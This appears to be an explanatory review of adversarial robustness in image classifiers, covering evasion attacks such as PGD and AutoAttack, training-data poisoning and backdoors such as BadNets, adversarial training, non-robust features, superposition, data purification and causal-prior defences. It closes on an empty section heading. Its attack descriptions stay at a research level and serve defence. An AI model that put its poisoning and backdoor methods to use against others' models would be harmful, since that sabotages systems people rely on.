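# Causal priors and data purification as defences against adversarial perturbations

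## What are adversarial perturbations, causal priors and data purification?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model err. The standard target is an image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. An attacker alters the pixels so slightly that a person still sees a dog, but the program outputs "ship". A related kind of attack tampers with the pictures the program learns from. Causal priors and data purification are two proposed defences. A causal prior is an assumption about which things cause which, built into a model's structure or training. Data purification passes possibly tampered data through a generative model, a model that has learned what natural data look like, to remove the tampering. The two ideas developed in separate literatures. *Robust Modeling through Causal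 Priors and Data Purification in Machine Learning* (Bhat, 2024), a doctoral thesis, covers both.

### From pixels to a label

Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a neural network receives it as 3,072 numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies those numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so on. The later layers output the network's representation of the image, a numerical description of it. If training went well, images of cats have similar representations even when their pixels are very different. The last layer turns the representation into ten scores, one for each category, and the category with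 the highest score becomes the label.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's scores are on labelled examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to change each weight so that the loss falls. The model can learn any pattern in the training pictures that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would notice it or think it relevant. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change a picture so that the loss rises.

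### Perturbations within a limit

Without some limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, since anyone can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a ship. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the usual definition. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a classifier $f$ that gives category $c$ the score $f(x)_c$, a perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

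The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $8/255$ means eight steps, or about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by at most this amount. Researchers choose such limits so that no permitted change alters the true label.

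The simplest way to find a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one full-size step, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, where $L$ is the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the limit after each one. It is slower but a much stronger attack.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the 8/255 convention. It reports that even simple algorithms detect such perturbations almost perfectly, and that results on tiny CIFAR-10 images do not carry over well to larger ones. The point about image size seems fair, but the detection result is weak reassurance because the attacks were not designed to evade a detector. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite work that evaded ten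 detection methods and conclude that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as defending against them.

### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack perturbs a trained model's inputs at test time, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves after training.

Poisoning comes in several forms. In targeted poisoning the attacker wants the model to mislabel a few particular test images, and leaves those images untouched. In a backdoor attack the attacker plants a flaw that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The first such attack, BadNets in 2017, stuck a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, so that the network came to associate the patch with the attacker's category. Clean-label attacks are subtler, since the attacker perturbs the pictures but leaves the labels correct, and someone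 checking the data by eye finds nothing amiss. (Some poisoners simply want to ruin the model altogether, but then the drop in accuracy gives them away.)

Bhat writes poisoning as an optimisation problem on two levels. In simplified notation:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in \text{targets}} L\big(F(x;\phi(\delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi(\delta) = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\phi),\, y_i\big).$$

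The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which an unsuspecting developer finds the weights $\phi$ that best fit the data, including the perturbations $\delta_i$. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim of making the resulting network $F$ give the targets the label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The attacker therefore has to predict the result of a whole training run, usually while altering only 0.1% to 10% of the images and keeping each change within a bound such as 8/255.

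Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Perturbations made against one network often fool another, however, so a black-box attacker can train a substitute and attack that. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

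### Measuring a defence

The main measure for evasion is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has perturbed them within the limit. An ordinarily trained network, included on the RobustBench leaderboard for comparison, correctly labels 94.78% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

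Researchers measure targeted and backdoor poisoning by the poison success rate, the share of targeted or triggered test inputs that the poisoned model assigns to the attacker's category. A lower rate means a better defence. A targeted attack may aim at a single image, so that one trained model gives only a success or a failure, and researchers have to repeat the whole experiment many times. Bhat ran one such attack 100 times. The rate means little without clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model gets right, because a defender could defeat any poison by blurring the training images beyond recognition. Papers on purification, such as *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), therefore report both.

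Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require ruling out every perturbation within the limit, which Croce and colleagues note is computationally intractable in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This count is only an upper bound, because a better attack might have broken some of those images, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the leaderboard, reduces this problem. It runs two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, then an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, then one that needs no gradients. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

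Even AutoAttack can fail against a defence that isn't robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, though misclassified images may still lie well within the perturbation limit. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

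Attacks of this kind are adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. Only an adaptive attack tests a defence, because when any other attack fails, the misclassified images may still exist and merely be harder for that method to find. On the leaderboard, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but further attacks, mainly repeated runs of the gradient-free attack, reduced this to 7.40%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively, and concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. Adaptive evaluation is important for purifiers used at test time, which typically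 involve both randomness and long loops of computation. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard because standard attacks overestimate their robustness.

### Adversarial training

The defence against which others have to compete is adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs that the training procedure keeps recomputing against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

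$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on a perturbed image. The maximum over $\delta \in S$ represents the attacker, who chooses the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The minimum over $\theta$ represents the defender, who chooses the weights that make this average as low as possible.

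Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of size 2, limiting the total change to each pixel value to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and then updated the weights on the resulting images. Updating the weights creates new weak points, so the perturbations have to be recomputed on each pass through the data. With seven extra gradient computations per update, training takes roughly eight times as much compute.

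If the inner maximum is small for an image, then no perturbation in $S$ fools the network on it. But PGD finds only a good candidate for the maximum, and experiments support the conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. The formula also doesn't cover changes outside $S$. Training this way lowers accuracy on clean images. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of them correctly, against 95.2% after normal training, and its accuracy fell to 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack. The best entry on RobustBench has since reached 73.71% under attack.

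### Causes, confounders and interventions

Unlike adversarial training, causal approaches make an assumption about why a label is correct. They usually state it as a structural causal model, which consists of a directed graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes plus some noise.

Bhat simulated students taking an oral exam, and three of the variables make a convenient small graph. Communication skill $C$ affects explanatory ability $E$, and both affect the quality of the presentation $P$:

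$$C \to E, \qquad C \to P, \qquad E \to P.$$

The equations are $E = 2C + T + \text{noise}$, where $T$ is technical skill, and $P = 1.5E + 0.5C + \text{noise}$. $C$ confounds the relation between $E$ and $P$ because it causes both. Someone who only observed students and fitted a line to the data would find that each extra point of $E$ goes with about 1.67 extra points of $P$, given that all the sources of variation in the simulation have the same spread. Explaining well accounts for only 1.5 of those points, and the rest comes from communication skill, which tends to be high when $E$ is high.

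An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose a coach could fix every student's $E$ at a chosen value. This deletes the arrow from $C$ to $E$ in the graph and replaces the equation for $E$ with a constant. The other equations stay the same, and raising $E$ by one point now raises $P$ by exactly 1.5 points.

Photographs also have confounders. A pasture makes a picture more likely to show both a cow and green ground. Green ground therefore predicts "cow" in the training data, but it is a spurious feature because it isn't part of what makes the label correct. Recolouring the ground is an intervention that doesn't change the correct label.

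The word "prior" fits because the graph has to come mostly from outside the data. Bhat explains that observational data usually narrow the graph down only to a class of graphs that imply the same statistical independences, in which some arrows can point either way. The arrows a graph leaves out are its informative part, and they are also the hardest to justify.

### Three kinds of generative model

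A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $e$ compresses an image $x$ into a probability distribution over a short list of hidden numbers $z$, and the decoder $d$ rebuilds the image from a sample of $z$. Training maximises $\mathbb{E}_{e(z|x)}[\log d(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(e(z|x)\,\|\,m(z))$. The first term is high when the rebuilt image resembles the original. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a simple reference distribution $m$. Bhat and others use causal graphs to relate the hidden numbers to each other.

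An energy-based model assigns each image a number, the energy $G(x)$, which is low for natural images and high for unnatural ones. In the model's simplest form, the probability of an image is $e^{-G(x)}/Z$. The constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible images, which is too large a sum to compute, but the slope of the energy does not depend on it. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of images drawn from the model itself. Langevin dynamics makes an image more natural by repeatedly taking a small step down the slope and adding a little random noise.

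A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the time $t$ grows, and a network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. The prediction also indicates the direction in which images become more probable, so *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) can describe a diffusion model as an energy-based model with a separate energy for each noise level.

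### Two uses of purification

A purifier is a generative model that replaces a possibly tampered image with a similar, natural-looking one. Defenders use purifiers at two points, and both uses are called "purification".

Input purification cleans each test image just before classification. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add a controlled amount of noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. They prove that the distributions of clean and perturbed images become more similar as the noise increases, so enough noise masks any perturbation. Too much noise also masks what the image shows, so the defender has to find a level in between.

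Training-data purification cleans the training set once, before a classifier learns from it. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with energy-based models, diffusion models or both. Test inputs then go directly to the trained classifier without being purified.

Success at cleaning training data does not imply success at purifying test inputs, or vice versa. The ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard learned from untampered data, which is the best that cleaning could provide, yet its robust accuracy is zero. Targeted poisoning puts the flaw in the classifier's weights and leaves the target image unaltered, so a purifier at test time has no perturbation to remove. The attackers' options differ too, because a poisoner must commit to a set of altered images before someone else trains the model, while a white-box evasion attacker has access to the finished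 purifier and classifier and can try perturbations on both together until one succeeds.

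## Do fragile features come from the data or from the training?

RobustBench lists zero robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained network, which is typical of such networks when they are trained on untampered pictures. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reports a similar result for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is about the easiest task in the field. A normally trained network classified 99.56% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.04% under attack. If clean data can ever be enough to make a network robust, it must be clean in some stronger sense than untampered.

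Fragile features may come from the data, because ordinary photographs may contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In that case, someone could in principle remove the patterns. Alternatively, the training procedure may create the weakness in the weights, even though the same photographs could be used to train a robust model. There is good evidence for both explanations, and the case for the training procedure has grown stronger since 2019.

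### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation:

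$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A measure of how furry an animal looks might pass both tests. A useful non-robust feature passes only the usefulness test, because an attacker can make it point to the wrong label. Normal training rewards usefulness alone, so nothing in the loss discourages fragile features. (Nor does the definition ask whether a feature is part of what makes the label correct, which is where causal accounts come in.)

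To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They chose a new category for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image with PGD until a normally trained network put it in that category, and labelled it with that category. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is a little over 2/255 per value if spread evenly over the image. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

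With new categories chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it reached 87.9%. But when the categories are random, a perturbation towards "frog" might add a faint trace of real frog shape that the network could learn from. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found it could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

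Ilyas and colleagues also relabelled by a fixed rule, moving each category to the next one in the list, so that every dog was labelled a frog. A network that relied on the visible shape would score perfectly on this training set and then classify every test dog as a frog. Accuracy on the real test photographs was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the ImageNet version. These figures are lower but more convincing, since it is hard to see how a network could reach them without learning something from the perturbations that also occurs in real frogs.

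The result has held up. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirmed it on CIFAR-10, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the experiment on five biomedical image datasets. To a radiologist, the altered images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled.

It also suggests that perturbations made against one network fool others because networks trained separately on similar photographs learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the dogs-as-frogs data, and transferred perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from it. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed some perturbations that do not transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful fragile features exist and are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

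### Taking the fragile patterns out

If the weakness lies in the photographs, removing the fragile patterns should make normal training safe. Ilyas and colleagues tested this too, using an adversarially trained network. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and altered its pixels by gradient descent until its representation in the network nearly matched that of $x$. They then gave the altered image the label of $x$. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, patterns in $x$ that the robust network does not use should not carry over.

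As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, without an attack and with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training method and images | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
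| Normal training, images rebuilt from the normal network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Normal training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The "robustified" images do make a difference, since the control images give no robustness. But at the larger limit, the new network is less than a third as robust as the one used to build its training set. Filtering the images also requires a network that has already been adversarially trained, so a defender could simply use that network instead.

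Later, harsher tests found little robustness in networks trained on robustified images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, attacked such networks with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 19.49% against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.5, and 12.37% when each pixel value could change by 4/255. Training on the same images without the random flips and crops that most developers apply gave only 8.24% and 4.27%, so even this limited robustness depends partly on how the network is trained. At the usual limit of 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found a robust accuracy of 61.6% for an adversarially trained network and 2.0% for a network trained normally on robustified images.

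Nobody has yet produced a training set that makes normal training robust at the standard perturbation limit. Purifying a training set is unlikely to produce one, because a purifier is designed to remove what an attacker has added, and the fragile patterns were already in the original photographs.

### The same patterns under other kinds of training

Li and colleagues also disputed whether non-robust features should be called features. They used self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels and then fits a simple classifier to its representations. Their three methods were contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one image, masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models. All three produce good representations from natural images. If fragile patterns were as informative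 as ordinary visual features, the methods should also work on images that contain only those patterns.

Non-robust features mostly don't stay useful when the training method changes. Li and colleagues tested ordinary supervised training and three other methods, divided each method's accuracy by what it achieves on natural images, and took the lowest result. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for images with only robust features and 0.307 for images with only non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, it was 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, like a backdoor trigger, which also predicts a label without meaning anything.

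This objection seems weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues made a claim about the link between a pattern and a label. A method that never receives labels may well discard a faint pattern even if it is linked to a label, so the objection doesn't explain the 43.7%.

What the experiments do show is that the training objective helps determine which fragile patterns a network picks up. Li and colleagues made a set of non-robust images by attacking a contrastive network. Contrastive learning on those images reached 60.02% accuracy, but supervised learning reached only 18.71%. Perturbations also transferred poorly between objectives: an attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. (The separation is only partial, since a simplified version of the contrastive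 attack got accuracy down to 33.20%.)

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) worked out mathematically how normal training could make a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Feature purification changes the network's weights, not the images, so it is different from data purification.

Their theorems rest on a sparse coding assumption, which is that every input is a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of basic patterns:

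$$x = Mz + \xi .$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the patterns, which are at right angles to each other. The vector $z$ gives the amount of each pattern in the input, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with $k$ smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum, $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, in which all the patterns matter roughly equally. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold.

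After normal training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, leaving out constants:

$$w_i \;\approx\; M_j \;+\; \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'} .$$

The $M_j$ part detects one pattern and is robust. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a small trace of every other pattern in the dictionary.

In the main theorem's case, $k = d^{0.36}$. If $d = 10{,}000$, then $k$ is about 28 and each trace is about 0.003 times the size of the main part. A natural input contains only about 28 patterns, so it barely activates the mixture. An attacker can add a tiny amount of all 10,000 patterns at once, each with the sign that does the most damage. The mixture responds about $\sqrt{d} = 100$ times as strongly to this perturbation as to a natural input of the same length (again ignoring constants and logarithms). The traces in different neurons line up, so their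 effects add.

The mixture comes from gradient descent. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average over the training images. The weighted sum of all the patterns always correlates somewhat with the label, so each step adds a little of it to the weights. Natural images hardly activate it, so it barely affects the loss and training doesn't remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the trained network labels almost all clean inputs correctly, but that small perturbations make it mislabel almost all of them. This holds even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights. The direction of the perturbation depends on the patterns and the correct label but not on the network's random starting weights, so the same perturbation also fools separately trained networks.

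Adversarial training supplies inputs that do activate the mixtures. The mixtures raise the loss on these inputs, so gradient descent shrinks them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarially training a normally trained network with a simple one-step attack makes it robust to every attack method. For almost all inputs, no perturbation up to a certain length changes the predicted label. The weights change by only a vanishing fraction, and the network keeps nearly all of what it had learned.

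In this model, no amount of extra clean data would help, even though there is a robust network that fits the clean data equally well. Much of the fragility therefore comes from gradient descent. The data still matter, because Allen-Zhu and Li point out that normal training gives the most robust classifier for some simpler kinds of data. The theorem is also compatible with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. By their definition, the dense direction is a useful non-robust feature, since it correlates with the label and a small push reverses it. Allen-Zhu and Li explain how a network comes to rely on such a feature even when it has better ones.

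It is less clear how far this applies to real networks. Microsoft Research calls the finding very provisional in its summary of the work and notes that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adversarially training a deeper network, ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 raised its robust accuracy from 0% to over 42% while barely changing the direction of most neurons' weights. The results in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* fit the finding less neatly. On the paper's measure of how well a network has learned each kind of feature, a normally trained MNIST network scores 88.11% for non-robust features and 44.61% for robust ones. Adversarial training both strengthened the robust features and suppressed the non-robust ones, so it seems to do more than remove a residue.

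### Features that share dimensions

The theorem gives every pattern a direction of its own. Real networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A layer with two dimensions can represent seven categories by spreading seven directions around a circle, but they cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

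$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features chosen so that their terms add up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several categories, and the correct answer is the category with the most, so the true label is known after any perturbation. The network must compress the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than categories. The researchers calculated the best possible perturbation from the directions in that layer. PGD found almost the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random directions scored 0).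 When the layer had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested.

Training data affect this geometry. When Stevinson and colleagues made the evidence for different categories strongly correlated, separately trained networks learned nearly identical geometries, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence was uncorrelated, 5% of attacks transferred.

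The results for image classifiers are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a CIFAR-10 network. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten categories, its geometry predicted how a perturbation would affect the remaining categories, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Standard classifiers usually have hundreds of dimensions just before the output, so crowding there probably explains little of their vulnerability on CIFAR-10 unless something compresses the representation. A strong penalty on large weights can compress it, and in a network without the narrow layer, this penalty raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

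Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, raise the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small models that compress 100 features into 20 units, they found that more superposition made the models more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they could show only that adversarially trained versions have representations that are easier to break down into separate features, which is an indirect sign of less superposition. Nobody has a way to change superposition directly in such a network and test the effect on robustness.

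Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. That seems right, because Allen-Zhu and Li derived vulnerability in a setting where all the patterns are at right angles and the input has enough dimensions for all of them. Superposition still matters for cleaning the data, because the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on how a network stores it.

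### More data for adversarial training

Extra data do help when training is adversarial. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training discards the fragile patterns, which leaves less usable information in each image, so a network needs more images to learn equally well. An early success, a 2019 model trained with additional unlabelled photographs, has a robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255 on RobustBench. Developers have since used diffusion models and similar generators to make millions of new CIFAR-10-like images. This had raised the record to 70.69% by 2023, and a change of architecture then added less than half a percentage point.

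Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much the quantity and quality of generated images matter. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images. Seven versions of the image generators supplied the data. The researchers scored their quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. It ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. One of the formulas they fitted to the resulting loss was

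$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B_q}{D^{\beta}} + E_q ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither affects $E_q$, which depends on image quality. By their estimate this floor is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a perfect one, so even an unlimited supply of slightly wrong images has a cost.

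The formulas also indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. A much bigger run, using 300 million different generated images mixed with real ones, then produced the RobustBench record of 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%. All of these networks were trained adversarially, with ten PGD steps per update, so the results are not evidence that good images could replace adversarial training.

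Scaling much further looks impractical with present methods. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited compute. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The gains from scaling may also be specific to image classifiers, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

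Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Perturbations made to fool a robust network sometimes change what a picture shows, even within the 8/255 limit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network got wrong, and used the answers to judge 727 of them invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong category. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people would have correctly classified all the test images they weren't shown, they would average 90.46% on the full set, close to the predicted ceiling. The three people were all members of the research team, so this agreement is suggestive at best.

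## Why would relying on causes make a network harder to fool?

Causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability claim that fragile features are mostly spurious, so a network that used only what makes the label correct would give an attacker little to exploit. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, argue for this in detail. Their argument has four steps:

1. The correct label depends on a picture's content, such as the kind of animal in it, and not on its style, such as texture or lighting.
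2. A perturbation too small for people to notice leaves the content as it was.
3. Normal training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so networks come to rely on style as well as content.
4. Attackers exploit this reliance on style, so a network that relied on content alone would keep giving the right answer.

The claim that small perturbations preserve content is hard to dispute for most pictures, and *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) makes it a condition of a valid attack. The argument's weak point is its final inference, because a network has to estimate the content from pixels. A perturbation can change its estimate of what the animal is even when the picture still shows a dog.

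### How an image links style to its label

Zhang and colleagues draw a graph in which content $C$ causes both the image $X$ and the label $Y$, while style $S$ causes only the image:

$$C \to Y, \qquad C \to X, \qquad S \to X.$$

They assume that content and style are independent. The causes of the attacker's perturbation $E$ are the image, the label and the weights of the network under attack. Setting $E$ to zero gives ordinary photographs.

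In this graph, style has no effect on the label and by itself carries no information about it. Once the image is known, style does carry information about the label, because the image is a common effect of content and style. Suppose the brightness of a wall in a photograph is the lightness of its paint plus the strength of the light falling on it. Knowing the lighting alone doesn't help predict the paint. But if the wall looks medium grey, strong light means dark paint and weak light means pale paint.

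The graph therefore allows the relation between image and label to be split up by style:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, s).$$

Perturbed images have a similar sum. Zhang and colleagues argue that an imperceptible perturbation cannot change the style much, so the damage must come through the second factor, the link between style and label. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability originates in networks' excessive focus on this link. (Their training method tries to make the link the same for natural and perturbed images.)

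I doubt that the graph supports this conclusion. Someone who wants to know the colour of the paint should take the lighting into account, so the link that appears once the image is known is legitimate information. A spurious feature usually means something like the cow's pasture, which predicts the label on its own. This graph has no such feature because its content and style are independent, so a classifier that used only style would do no better than guessing. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found do predict labels on their own, so they must carry some content by the graph's definitions.

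A graph can represent the pasture if it includes a confounder that affects both image and label, as the graph in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* does. Adding the confounder corrects the account of spurious features, but the network still has to estimate content from pixels.

### Changes that the label follows

Causal coefficients do have a provable advantage against some changes. Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$ through $Y = \beta X + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Someone then sets $X$ to a value $x$ from outside, and a predictor with coefficient $b$ guesses $bx$. Its average squared error, or risk, is

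$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - bx)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[((\beta - b)x + \eta)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big((\beta - b)x\big)^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero and the intervention does not affect it. If $b = \beta$, the risk is $\sigma^2$ for every $x$. For any other $b$, a large enough $x$ makes the risk arbitrarily large, so only the causal coefficient has a finite worst case.

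In Bhat's simulated exam, this protection makes predictions for ordinary students less accurate. If every source of variation has variance 1, the fitted slope of 1.67 has a risk of 1.08 on these students, compared with 1.25 for the causal slope of 1.5. But if a coach sets everyone's ability 12 points above average, the risk of the fitted slope rises to 5.25, while that of the causal slope stays at 1.25.

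*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the general result for linear models with many features. The causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk over all changes that neither act directly on $Y$ nor alter the mechanism that produces $Y$ from the features.

The changes in this result can be arbitrarily large. For limited changes, Bühlmann describes a method called anchor regression, which uses an observed outside variable $A$, such as the country each data point came from. Write $r = Y - bX$ for the prediction error and $r_A$ for the part of it that $A$ predicts. Over a class of shifts whose permitted size grows with $\gamma$, the worst-case risk is exactly

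$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - r_A)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_A^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, minimising this gives ordinary least squares. Larger values put more weight on errors that vary with $A$. The solution approaches the causal coefficients only as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, and only under further conditions on how $A$ acts. *Anchor regression* (2018) notes that a very large $\gamma$ worsens predictions on unshifted or moderately shifted data. So even for shifts of this kind, the causal coefficients are generally not the best choice when the shifts are small, and adversarial perturbations are small by definition.

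### Changes made after the label is fixed

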